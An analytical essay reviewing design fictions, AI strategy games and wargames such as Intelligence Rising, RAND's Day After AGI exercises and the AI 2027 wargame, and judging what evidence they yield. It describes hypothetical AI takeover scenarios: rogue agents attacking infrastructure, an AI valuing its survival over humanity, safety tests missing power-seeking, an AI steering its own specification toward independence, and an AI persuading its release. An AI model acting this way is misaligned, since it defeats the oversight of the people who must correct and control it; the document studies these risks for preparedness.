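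The designer may have started with a vague worry that the assistant would misunderstand what its owner wanted. To write the page, the designer had to decide what counts as unused, who would notice the mistake, who could reverse it and how long that would take. Those decisions make the failure specific enough for engineers to look for. They can list the services that show no activity when everything is working and test what the assistant does with them.

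The help page is not evidence that a real assistant would make this mistake. An assistant built on a capable language model might recognise an emergency pendant immediately and fail in some other way that nobody had thought to include in the page.

### Counting the harms in stories

Most design fictions come from a few designers, who may share the same worries. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) instead asked 156 residents of European Union countries to write stories of about 300 words on how generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, could harm the news environment in five years' time. A third were news consumers, a third content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and a third technology developers.

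The researchers removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that they suspected a language model had written. That left 119 stories, 35 from consumers, 41 from creators and 43 from developers. They sorted the harms into ten themes: well-being, labour, autonomy, legal rights, media quality, security, trustworthiness, politics, social cohesion and education.

Journalism got worse in nearly every story, often because news organisations valued speed over accuracy. Many writers in all three groups also described job losses, fake news and a more divided public. In one story, evidence that seems impossible to refute ruins a man's reputation. In another, former journalists are linked to a group that hacks a radio station.

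News consumers wrote most about well-being, including addiction and mental illness, and about not knowing which news to trust, while content creators focused on the quality of journalism. A few developers imagined people losing control of AI, but no content creator wrote about that or any other threat to human autonomy. Only news consumers raised copyright in their stories, although writers and illustrators seem to have more at stake.

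These differences are a reason to ask more than one kind of person, but they don't show what each group knows. Kieslich and colleagues told participants to choose a main character from their own group, so consumers had to write about consumers, which may explain some of the emphasis on personal well-being. A fairer comparison would assign characters at random, so that some participants wrote about a group other than their own.

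The introduction may also have suggested some of the harms that participants described. Before writing, they read about the technology's limitations, including inaccuracy, bias and poor attribution of sources, and all of these later appeared among the harms. Their stories are therefore weak evidence that they would have foreseen these risks on their own.

*My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024) used a similar method with 106 people in the United States. This time the stories could describe good or bad effects, and participants also explained why those effects mattered to them. The effects they expected varied with their social background and attitudes to AI. A company that asked only its own staff might therefore miss harms that other people would raise.

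Both studies offered a bonus for the 10% of stories that the researchers judged best on qualities such as creativity and plausibility. The bonus probably encouraged people to take care, but it may also have discouraged them from describing events that seemed absurd, as some real failures do before they happen.

More recently, researchers have had language models write the stories. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) includes instructions for a model to write a story about AI harming the media in 2029, without resolving the problem or explaining the story's lesson. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues also had models write stories, but left people to think about the harms.

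Zhao and colleagues began with 38 health products, such as heart-rate monitors that use a phone's camera. For each one, a language model described possible users, benefits, harms and failures. It then played the people involved, while a simulated environment responded to their actions. In one scene, a doctor opens a tool for assessing stress across cultures. The tool displays a score of 7.3 out of 10 for the patient and a note that he may be masking his emotions in a "Southeast Asian expression style". A model then condensed each simulation into a five-sentence story.

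People who read the stories spread their answers more evenly over 17 types of harm, whereas 79.1% of the answers from people who didn't read them concerned privacy and well-being. The stories seem to have drawn attention to risks that people otherwise overlooked.

A wider spread of harms isn't necessarily more accurate. If most of the harm from health products involves privacy and well-being, the people who read no stories had a better sense of proportion. The model's plan for each story also included a harm and a way of failing, so readers may have been recognising harms rather than imagining them. Giving another group the same harms as a plain list would show how much the storytelling contributed.

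### Fiction as forecast

A study of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein offers some evidence on whether fiction writers can foresee technology. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to collect and score their predictions. Asimov did best and Heinlein worst. In a 2022 essay, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky concluded that the record was mixed, but not bad enough to justify dismissing long-range forecasts altogether.

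This is better evidence about the authors than about fiction. Readers can hold Asimov to a forecast such as his 1964 newspaper article on the world of 2014, but the plots of his robot stories didn't commit him to a date, or even to believing that the events were likely. A good score for his forecasts would therefore not show that his stories were accurate.

The scoring also measures something close to precision, the share of predictions that came true. To know what share of important developments the three men predicted, someone would also have to list the ones they missed. The three were also among the most famous science fiction writers of their time, perhaps partly because some of their ideas had seemed farsighted, so they weren't a random sample of the field.

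Designers can reply that accuracy is the wrong standard, because they write fiction to open up questions. Kieslich and colleagues' study of the news similarly describes scenario writing as a search for plausible futures rather than a prediction. A story about Hearth cancelling an emergency pendant may lead the company to change its cancellation rule, which would make the story useful even if the accident never happened.

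The reply is convincing while a team is deciding what to investigate, but less so once the stories influence how much money or regulation a risk receives. Kieslich and colleagues connect their work to the concern with "reasonably foreseeable risks" in the European Union's AI Act. A regulator choosing between ten such risks needs some idea of how likely each one is. Writers who present a scenario as a forecast, as in AI 2027, have also accepted accuracy as a standard.

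Design fiction can be tested even when its aim is to raise questions. Researchers could randomly assign teams working on the same product to read a short fiction, a plain list of the same risks, or only the product description. Each team would then write down what it wanted to find out before launch. Engineers who didn't know what each team had read would mark the questions that were new and could change the design. Six months later, the researchers would count how many of those questions had led to a change or to the discovery of a real fault. If the teams that read the list did as well as those that read the story, the company wouldn't need to write the story.

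## How do AI strategy games work, and what do they report?

In an AI strategy game, each character is controlled by a player with their own aims, whereas in a design fiction one writer controls them all. A plan that looked sound to one team may fail because another team lied, refused to cooperate or moved first.

Intelligence Rising is one of the best documented of these games. It grew out of a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017. The role-play "did not end well", according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the centre, took part and later developed the game with colleagues. The first versions had almost no rules. From 2019 the designers added fixed teams, resources and dice, which made the games more consistent and meant the facilitator needed less expertise.

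### How a round works

Four teams, usually of two or three people, represent the United States, China and two technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. A game lasts about four hours and has four to six rounds, each covering two years. According to the players' briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, each team takes two actions a round, at least one of them in public. An action can be almost anything within the team's power, such as passing a law, hacking a rival or blockading an island. The teams negotiate, then commit to their actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator works out the results of all the actions together.

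The limit of two actions forces teams to neglect some problems. If the US team faces rising unemployment, a wave of disinformation, rumours of a secret Chinese project and an approaching election, it can deal with only two of them. One of the two actions may be secret, so a company can sign a safety agreement and break it in the same round.

Each team also assigns its AI talent to projects on a technology tree, a chart of which advances must come before others. Talent stands for researchers, data and computing power. One branch of the tree covers language and knowledge of the world, and the other covers systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The top of the tree is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team can build it as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the game means a single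 system pursuing goals, or as a broad collection of AI services.

Advances along the way increase a team's resources. In the briefing's examples, a general language model adds one unit of talent, a product that continues a user's text adds one unit of budget, and automated propaganda adds one unit of soft power (influence). The facilitator also tracks each team's hard (military) power and cyber power.

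Six-sided dice decide whether an action succeeds, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. If a 5 or 6 on any die is enough, the chance of success with n dice is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ:

One die: 33%

Two dice: 56%

Three dice: 70%

Four dice: 80%

In the early version that Avin and colleagues described, a research project got one die for each unit of talent. A team that put two units into a general language model would succeed 56% of the time. Success would earn the team a third unit, which would raise its next project's chance to 70%. Teams that get ahead therefore tend to stay ahead. The designers had seen something similar in 2019 at the AI company DeepMind, where leading researchers attracted others.

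A team wins by safely building transformative AI, or by keeping one of its powers three points above the next highest for a full round. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if any team builds transformative AI without enough safety. Teams can prepare by researching safety technologies, but a dice roll usually determines whether they pass the final check.

If several teams deploy their systems in the last round, each team rolls separately to determine whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system causes a bad ending. If each system has a 70% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending is 70% with one team, 49% with two, and 34% with three. A close race is therefore more dangerous than a clear lead, even if nobody plays badly. Separate rolls assume that the systems fail independently. If two companies had copied the same safety method, it might work for both or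 fail for both, so the second company would add less danger.

### What the facilitators remembered

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. The other 38 were for existing groups:

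| Type of group | Games |
|---|---|
| Think tanks and non-governmental organisations | 7 |
| University courses | 7 |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 |
| Student groups | 6 |
| AI companies | 4 |
| Academic groups | 3 |
| Insurance companies | 2 |
| Other | 3 |

In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In 25 games, these players were the majority. The designers found most groups by word of mouth, so the players came largely from circles already concerned about AI risk. Their knowledge probably made the discussions more realistic, but they may also have arrived expecting a race that ends badly.

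The lessons come from three facilitators, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who had also helped design the game. They had filled in a report form after only 17 of the games. They had also written client reports for about a quarter of the games, but beyond these records they had to rely on memory. Alexander Saeri, who had facilitated none of the games, gave each facilitator his own forms to reread. Each then listed answers to three questions, about lessons for policymakers, recurring events and changes in his own views, and they sorted the answers into groups together.

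The facilitators wrote their lists separately, which kept them from agreeing with whoever spoke first. But they had compared notes for years, so their recollections were not independent, as they acknowledge. Dramatic games are also easier to remember, and a facilitator will probably recall a simulated nuclear war better than an hour spent arguing about data protection. The results are mostly reported as happening "in most games" or "in quite a few games", without counts that would let a reader check.

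Companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They spent a lot of time persuading governments that safety mattered, while putting most of their own talent into making AI more capable. Theft was among the most common events, and teams often discovered late in the game that a rival had stolen their research. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. In around a third of the most recent games, competition for computer chips led China to seize factories in Taiwan. These disruptions slowed AI development but did not stop it.

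### Separating choices from rules

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the game rule behind most of the recurring storylines, which helps separate what the players chose from what the designers built in.

| Recurring storyline | Rule or ruling behind it | What players decided |
|---|---|---|
| Global stability falls from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3 by the fourth round | New AI products create problems, and each government has two actions | Which problems to tackle |
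| Elections distract the US government | The US team faces an election every two rounds | How much effort to spend on winning |
| China nationalises AI companies more easily than the US does | The facilitator makes the US team pass extra checks for opposition in Congress or the courts | Whether to try |
| Parties break agreements to slow down | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or defect | Whether to defect |
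| China and its technology company act as one | None; the facilitator introduces them as separate teams | To sit together and plan jointly |

The last storyline is the only one that the rules don't encourage. The Chinese teams formed their alliance without being told to, and players spent most of their turns around the same table. The alliance is evidence of what the players thought a Chinese company would do, but not of what one would do. Most games took place in Britain, other European countries or the United States, and many players were more comfortable in Western roles.

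Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the slowness of governments shouldn't be counted as a discovery. But the players did decide how to use their actions, and some government teams were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were close to transformative AI. These teams may not have seen it coming, or been able to think of a useful policy in half an hour.

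The designers may already have the material to find out why government teams were slow to act in the 43 games studied. In 2023 they introduced a "policy tree", based on research into how governments could regulate advanced AI, but they left games with this tree out of the study. If government teams acted earlier when they could see a set of policies, their slowness without it came partly from a lack of ideas. If they were just as slow, the limit of two actions or the speed of the technology would be a more likely explanation.

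Broken agreements result partly from players' choices and partly from the game's design. The rules don't force any team to cheat, though at least one usually did. But asking players in secret whether they want to cheat reminds them that they can, and the facilitator also tells them how easy it would be, based on how much work went into verification. A real government might never think of violating a treaty, and if it did, it would have to work out for itself how easy that would be.

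The finding that relations became unstable when a Republican replaced a Democrat as US president has a different weakness, which is that players decide how the new president behaves, even though a rule produces the election. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. A player who exaggerates the change may break agreements that a real successor would keep.

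The games are better evidence about what people try in an AI race than about whether a race will happen. The designers made competition part of the game because they considered it likely, so a race in the game can't confirm that they were right. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*, a news report from March 2025, therefore goes too far when it describes the project as validating the fear that competition will lead to the reckless adoption of unsafe technology.

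### The delay that no team chose

No team in the 43 games delayed deploying transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players knew about the dangers, and some had argued for safety in their roles as company executives.

Players did sometimes pause before anyone had reached AGI or its equivalent, but they stopped accepting delays once a team had a dangerous system ready to use. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the early pauses often coincided with better outcomes, although they thought such caution was perhaps less realistic.

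The team may have rushed to deploy partly because the game was about to end. Suppose its system has a 60% chance of being safe, and one more round of research would raise that to 90%. Waiting is attractive if there will be another round, but in the last round it makes the system no safer and doesn't win the game, and a rival may deploy anyway. A real company that waits six months can use that time for testing. To check whether the ending caused the rush, a facilitator could keep the number of rounds secret and tell the team how much another round of research would improve its odds.

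The prospect of winning may also have mattered. Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences describes a separate AI game for thirty players, one of whom said that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals to pursue. This pressure is a flaw in the game only if real executives feel less of it. Executives have shareholders and salaries to think about, but unlike the players, they would also have to live with the consequences of an accident.

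The early pauses may not have caused the better endings. Groups that agreed to pause may have been more cooperative throughout. The facilitators also had considerable freedom to decide how events unfolded, and they believed that a pause gives people time to check a system's safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't say how many games included a pause, so readers can't compare the endings with and without one.

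### Do the games change people's minds?

The designers want the game to change players' beliefs. The first of the three purposes CSER lists for it is to make transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". Gruetzemacher told Axios he would like to play it with members of the Trump administration to help them realise that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination.

The facilitators were surprised by how much some players' beliefs changed. They thought players became more willing to discuss radical change, humbler about their own plans and more aware of the pressures on other countries and companies. In a typical game, the conversation also shifted from privacy, disinformation and bias in the first rounds to catastrophic risks later. But the technology became more dangerous as the game went on, so this shift doesn't necessarily mean that players changed their minds.

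Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that these are impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. In a preprint of the same paper, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) refer to a more rigorous evaluation of the players, then forthcoming, by Mani and colleagues. CSER mentions surveys before and after the game and promises papers based on them. The evaluation does not appear to have come out yet, so it is still unknown how large the effect is or whether it lasts.

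Even a large and lasting change in players' beliefs would not mean that those beliefs had become more accurate. The designers deliberately set AI progress to be faster than their own median estimate, so that players would conclude it might be faster than they had expected. That setting has since turned out closer to reality than the designers intended. But players could not have known that during the game, and a mistaken assumption would have been just as persuasive.

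The facilitators' own views also changed. They became more worried about a military conflict over AI, and more accepting of China "winning" the race if other countries kept their autonomy, partly because players acting as China tended to take safety seriously. But they warn that players who feel confident in a role may not be portraying it accurately. The facilitators may therefore have become more relaxed about China because of how the players, who were mostly Western, imagined it.

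Researchers could measure the effect of playing by randomly assigning people to the game or to four hours of reading and discussion on the same subjects, then questioning both groups again months later. If the questions included forecasts with definite dates, they could also check which group had become more accurate.

### A committee without opponents

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a different kind of exercise called Day After AGI. Ten to sixteen people play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The facilitator acts as the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the committee on an emergency set 12 to 18 months in the future, and the committee discusses courses of action and recommends a response. In a second turn the situation changes, usually for the worse. The exercise takes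 two hours and needs no preparation.

These games have no rival teams or dice, and the second turn follows the same script whatever the committee recommended in the first. Players therefore never learn whether their plan would have worked, but different groups face almost the same crisis, so researchers can compare their reactions. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the number of such exercises in the hundreds. Girven, a RAND researcher, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

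*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. It begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. No one knows who is responsible. A week later, investigators establish that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world, taken over factories and given no hint of what they want.

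Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had eleven analysts and one government staff member.

Every group wanted to know who had launched the attack, because the right response depended on it. If China was responsible, participants wanted to prepare for a possible move against Taiwan. If an AI had escaped human control, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They doubted that the United States could do both, so some looked for measures that would make sense whoever was behind the attack, such as isolating suspect data centres and better protecting power and water systems.

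The groups noticed that the responses conflicted, and that a quick wrong guess about the attacker could rule out the right response. Their uncertainty about the attacker's identity was not a finding, because the scenario's writers had withheld that information.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but participants did not know which machines were most vulnerable or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. They would need help from the machines' manufacturers, including some abroad. A remote off switch might also fail on a machine the attacker already controlled, so some participants suggested physical switches. Members of one group realised that the AI had probably compromised the communications they would need to organise any response.

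These problems are concrete enough for officials to investigate now. A government doesn't need to decide how likely a robot insurgency is before it finds out which companies can disable their robots remotely, or whether ministries could communicate without the public network.

The list of things to prepare depends on the crisis, however. In Robot Insurgency, participants asked for shutdown plans and backups for infrastructure. The *Infinite Potential* report on a scenario called Viral Uplift (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) lists better biological surveillance and early warning among the proposed capabilities. An organisation that wrote only cyberattack scenarios would get a long list of cyber defences, so a request that comes up in very different scenarios is more informative.

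One such request is for a government that can judge AI systems for itself. In Robot Insurgency, participants wanted to analyse the rogue agents quickly. A related problem came up in Two Moonshots, a game that Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) ran six times and describe in another *Infinite Potential* report. In the game, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and a leading US company then claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support. Participants had to decide whether to believe the technical claims. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, while those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the lead in return for an understanding with China.

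RAND's participants were more hopeful about cooperation than the results of Intelligence Rising would suggest. All four Robot Insurgency groups called for international cooperation, including with China, and saw value in a back channel that the two governments could set up in advance. But nobody played China, so no one could reject the offer, demand concessions over Taiwan or suspect that the rogue AI was an American weapon. In Intelligence Rising, another team could do all of these things, and agreements were rare and often broken. A useful next step would be to have a second team respond to the back channel that RAND's participants wanted.

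### Players with little power

The problems that come up in a game depend on which roles the players take. In Intelligence Rising, every team either develops AI or governs a country that does, and the main problems are theft, secrecy and treaties that nobody trusts. In RAND's game, the players form a committee with no rival teams, so their problems are mostly their own government's ignorance and lack of equipment. Early, free-form versions of Intelligence Rising included other kinds of teams, but its designers found that teams without advanced AI, or the authority to regulate it, had few options and seldom affected the outcome.

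Some newer games focus on narrower subjects, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) featured Science 2030, a role-play about the next five years of AI in science, with speakers from Google DeepMind and the charity that manages Intelligence Rising.

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to test whether their strategies would still work if AI progressed rapidly. Over three hours and four rounds, they played the roles of governments, AI laboratories, meat companies, makers of alternative proteins, funders, journalists and animal advocates. The scenario began in January 2029, with China promoting an AI-run system for raising caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa.

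Campaigns against the system achieved little, because it supplied cheap and reliable food. As the risk of war grew, governments cared more about food supplies than about animal welfare. In the first round, the US team banned cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, and this kept a promising alternative to farming from spreading in the United States. The government later revoked or froze the non-profit status of some advocacy groups.

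In one game, vegan employees at a large AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming. The strike worked at first, but then US laboratories achieved AGI, which could replace the strikers, and the government ordered the company to fire them. This failure could matter well beyond animal welfare, because some people count on the staff of AI companies to refuse dangerous work, and they would lose that protection if the companies no longer needed their staff.

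The game was a less fair test of public campaigns. Movements often need years to build support, but the advocates had four rounds and no prepared strategy. They could have used the same three hours to test a detailed plan, such as one for keeping a charity operating if it lost its non-profit status.

Both this game and an earlier version ended with the United States and China moving towards war, as many games of Intelligence Rising ended in conflict. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the organisers had adapted their game from an exercise based on AI 2027, a scenario in which the two countries are already racing to build advanced AI. They said afterwards that they would make players devote more actions to animals and fewer to the race.

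## What happens when a player takes the part of the AI?

In the exercise that the animal advocates adapted, someone plays the AI, a role missing from the advocates' own list. The AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, developed the exercise so that people could act out a period of very fast AI progress. In the scenario, AI becomes better than the best human researchers at building new AI, and superhuman systems exist by the end of 2027. The published version has two endings, one of them terrible for humanity, but players may reach others.

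*Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* gives the US president, China and the chief executive of a leading AI company as examples of roles. A facilitator runs the game in person. The organisers want an online version, in which language models could play the other characters, and hope that millions of people will eventually try it.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, played the AI in one of these games and described it in June 2025 in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. The people playing the president and chief of staff sat opposite him, and one person represented everybody who works on AI safety. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. The AI's abilities, including its skill at training more powerful AI systems, grew each round at the pace of AI 2027, whether or not that pace is realistic.

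An AI player can react to what the humans do, unlike the scripted rogue agents that Smith and colleagues used in RAND's Robot Insurgency. Leaving the role out also changes what the other players worry about. According to Sentient Futures' *AGI animals wargame*, an account of the Warsaw game, several teams tried to move AI tools from one job to another, for example from developing alternative proteins to choosing targets for a campaign. Nobody played the AI, so the tools had no aims of their own and could not refuse. The teams competed over who would have the technology and had little reason to ask whether anyone controlled it.

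### Rolling dice for the AI's values

Adler first rolled dice to determine his character's goals. The possible results include aligned goals, misaligned goals and combinations of the two. The game leaves this to chance because the organisers believe, as Adler does, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful systems might or might not share human values. Adler's AI was not evil, but it would choose its own survival over doing right by humanity if it could not do both.

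Unlike the safety roll in Intelligence Rising, this one comes at the start, and the players then have to deal with the AI for hours. The dice also stop the AI player from choosing a favourite villain. A mixed result like Adler's may be especially useful, because an AI with those values could behave well until something threatened it.

A count of how many games end badly is easy to misread, because it depends both on how often the dice make the AI misaligned and on how well people cope when it is.

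Chance of a bad ending = (chance of misaligned AI × chance of a bad ending with misaligned AI) + (chance of aligned AI × chance of a bad ending with aligned AI)

In a hypothetical version of the game, the AI is misaligned on a die roll of 1 to 4, and players lose three-quarters of the games with a misaligned AI and none of the others. They lose half of all games (2/3 × 3/4). If the organisers made the AI misaligned only on a 1 or 2, the same players would lose a quarter. Only the three-quarters figure reflects how people handle a misaligned AI, because the overall loss rate also depends on the organisers' opinion about how likely misalignment is.

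Interpreting the results therefore requires knowing the odds, but the organisers have published little about the rules. A game developer who offered to help with the online version complained that the AI 2027 summary contained "precious little mechanical information". For research, the organisers could secretly assign the AI's values instead of rolling dice. The other players would be just as uncertain, and the organisers could run as many games with each type of AI as they needed.

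### Playing something cleverer than yourself

Adler points out an obvious problem with his role, which is that the AI in the scenario should soon become smarter than he is. He thinks his plans were probably all worse than what a real superintelligence could come up with.

A player's success as the AI is therefore stronger evidence than a player's failure. If the player achieves the AI's aims, a more capable system with the same aims might too, provided that the facilitator's rulings were realistic and the other players were trying. If the player fails, a better planner might still have succeeded, so a government shouldn't conclude that its safeguards work just because they stopped Adler.

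The problem is smaller in the early rounds, when the AI is closer to human ability and a person can imitate a very good adviser or negotiator fairly well. By the last rounds, the player is imitating an AI unlike anything people have encountered.

The facilitator can make up for the player's limits by ruling that the AI finds a way to reach a goal even if the player can't think of one. But the outcome then depends on the facilitator's beliefs about superintelligence. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post in the newsletter *The Real AI*, describes another exercise based on AI 2027 in which the players themselves made this kind of judgement.

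That game took place in Washington, with well-known AI thinkers and current and former officials among the players. The AI openly went rogue, and governments shut down AI systems around the world. But the shutdown took a few months, and even then a very capable system was still running on a few computers. At the end, most players agreed that they had lost, because the surviving system would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else, perhaps in a way they would never think of.

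The players lost because of what they already believed a superintelligence could do. They may well have been right, but they did not play it out. The game did give them practice in organising a shutdown and showed them how a delay could matter, which is the more practical lesson. An official could investigate how many days it would take to shut down the largest data centres in several countries, and who would have to agree, without first settling what a superintelligence could do.

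The post also suggests that the players may have made a mistake by switching off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one, then behaving as if they had plenty of time to build safer systems. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether aligned AI systems could compete for power as effectively as misaligned ones, which AI researchers disagree about. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has discussed the assumption that they could, in which case the side with more resources should win. If that assumption holds, the players gave up humanity's best defence when they switched off the well-behaved systems. The post objects that this defence might require people to keep handing power to ever more capable AI systems, any of which could itself go wrong. A second group could replay the game from the shutdown with some trusted systems left running, but the facilitator would still have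 to decide how well those systems fought.

### Two cautious governments

Two other runs of the AI Futures exercise ended very differently. In one, the organisers made the US government much more worried about AI and much more competent than they expected it to be in reality. The government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

In the other, called "Optimal China", China had the cautious and competent government. It considered both the risk of human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The people playing the leading AI companies, Europe and the safety community acted as they expected those groups to act in reality. China could not get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

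A participant in both games attributed the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States had more computing power and international influence, so if talks failed, it could probably win the race, at some risk that AI would take over. China would probably lose, so it was happy to accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. In the first game, China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. When China asked for a pause, it had nothing to offer a leading country that didn't take the risk seriously.

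As an invented example, suppose the United States expects 90% of the benefits of advanced AI if it wins the race, and nothing if AI takes over. China proposes a safe pause followed by an equal split. If the US government puts the risk of takeover at *p*, racing is worth 90% × (1 − *p*) and the deal is worth 50%, so it should prefer the deal only if *p* is above about 44%. If China offered 80% of the benefits, the US should prefer the deal at any risk above about 11%. But a Chinese government that finds American dominance unacceptable can hardly make that offer.

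In this example, the result depends largely on how dangerous the US government thinks AI is, and the organisers changed something close to that between the two games. They gave the United States a government that wanted a pause and knew how to get one, so they could not treat its wish for a pause as a finding. The two results also cannot show how likely a pause is.

The games can still show what happens after the organisers have made their choice. In the first game, the other countries could have refused the American deal or cheated on it, as teams often did in Intelligence Rising, but no refusal or cheating spoiled it. In the second, China might have found an unexpected source of pressure. The explanation based on bargaining power can also be checked outside the game, for instance by asking what a government with little computing power could offer or withhold.

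Other differences may have affected the results. Someone connected with the second game thought China could have been bolder and pushed for a deal earlier. China had little time, because the scenario began about nine months before superintelligence. An earlier start might have let it build a coalition or catch up in computing power. The AI player also drew the AI's goals at random, so one group may have faced a more dangerous opponent than the other.

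To separate these influences, the organisers would need games in which both governments are cautious and games in which neither is, as well as the two they ran. Playing each of these four combinations with an aligned, a misaligned and a mixed AI would take 12 games, or 72 hours at about six hours each. That would give only one result per setup, and one bold or timid player could change any of them. Having several groups replay only the negotiation over a pause, from the same starting position, would test the bargaining explanation in less time.

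One discovery in the China game did not depend on assumptions about AI's goals. Conventional missile strikes destroyed many of the world's data centres, which immediately made Taiwan more important because it makes so many of the chips. If a month of Taiwan's production equalled 5% of the world's computing power before the strikes, and the strikes destroyed 80% of that power, a month's production would equal 25% of what was left. The participant noted that something similar could happen in peacetime if a much more efficient kind of AI needed a new type of chip.

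### Problems with testing, advice and instructions

In the China game, the AI wanted power but had ethical limits on how it would get it. The US companies' safety tests did not detect its desire for power because they mainly checked for flagrant misconduct, which the AI would not have committed. For example, a company might test whether its system would steal or commit sabotage, and fail to detect a power-seeking system that refuses to do either but accepts every additional responsibility it is offered.

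The facilitator may have partly caused the failure by deciding what the tests covered. Even so, a real company can check whether any of its own tests would have caught the AI in the game. Writing better tests is harder. The participant knew of no good ones for power-seeking or persuasion, because it is difficult to construct situations in which a system could realistically show either.

Persuasion had a large effect in these games. An AI that was very good at persuasion, but not yet superhuman, could effectively take over by influencing people. Once AIs passed a certain level of ability, everyone who mattered strategically needed AI advisers to keep up, and the AIs used conflicts between people to advance their own goals.

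This influence could make an otherwise manageable AI dangerous. AI companies write specifications, which set out how their models should behave. Suppose a model follows its specification and accepts correction, but would prefer more independence than its developers intended. When staff ask for its advice on revising the specification, the advice leans slightly towards independence. They adopt some of it, and the next model follows the new version. After several revisions, the specification reflects the AI's values more than those of the people who first wrote it, though no model has broken a rule.

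The company could look for this failure by comparing successive versions of the document and recording which changes an AI had suggested. It could also ask some staff to draft a revision without AI help. Both checks take so little effort that they are worth doing even if the problem is unlikely.

The participant was not sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. This doubt is reasonable because a game can exaggerate persuasion in two ways. The facilitator may simply rule that an argument works. Or the AI player may have to persuade the other players in person, in which case they are listening to a colleague and face no consequences outside the game for following bad advice. A real minister has more to lose and has staff whose job is to challenge advice. But a real AI could talk to far more people, for far longer, than one player can in an afternoon.

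Despite the doubt, the participant thought it might be wise to make AI systems more willing to accept correction and to take particular care to keep them from unduly influencing users. Obedience alone would not remove the risk, because a system could follow its specification and still be highly persuasive.

The third problem was who gets to instruct the AI. One of the AIs' goals was to follow their specification, and the players used OpenAI's as a reference. The AI put principles such as human rights first and its system prompt second. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a model gets from whoever deploys it. During a power struggle at a US company, it therefore mattered who physically controlled the computers and could write the system prompt. AIs with different system prompts also came into conflict.

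A loyal AI can be as much of a problem as a disloyal one. If two executives both claim to run the company, a model that obeys its system prompt will serve whichever of them can edit that prompt. Even if a volunteer imitated a superintelligence poorly, the company's board can still find out today how many people can edit the prompt, whether one person can change it alone, and whether anyone else would notice.

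### Giving the AI more players

In the AI Futures games, many people play humans and one person plays the AI. In *The Treacherous Turn*, a role-playing game whose rules came out in 2023, the players together play a single misaligned AI in the modern world, and a game master plays all the people who oppose it. The rulebook explains how the group can portray the AI and how the game master should portray the world around it. A short introductory scenario teaches players the rules and some basic ideas in AI safety by having them play a game-playing AI in an unfamiliar type of game.

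Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, recommended the game in *The Treacherous Turn is finished!* (2023) as a way to "red team" AI safety, or look for its weaknesses as an opponent would. Several people will probably think of more plans than one person would, and they can criticise each other's ideas before acting. This reduces the problem Adler described, although even a group of clever people is less capable than a superintelligence.

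The drawback is that one game master has to imagine every government, company and safety team. If the AI gets past a careless regulator, the players have found a weakness in the game master's version, and someone would have to check whether the real regulator shares it. The AI is also misaligned by definition, so the game can't help anyone judge how likely misalignment is or practise telling a safe AI from an unsafe one. The game would work best as a first step. The players could list the human decisions their AI relied on, and people who make such decisions in their jobs could say which were realistic.

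In an earlier set of games in 2002, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI trying to persuade another person to release it. The transcripts were withheld, so nobody else can assess the results.

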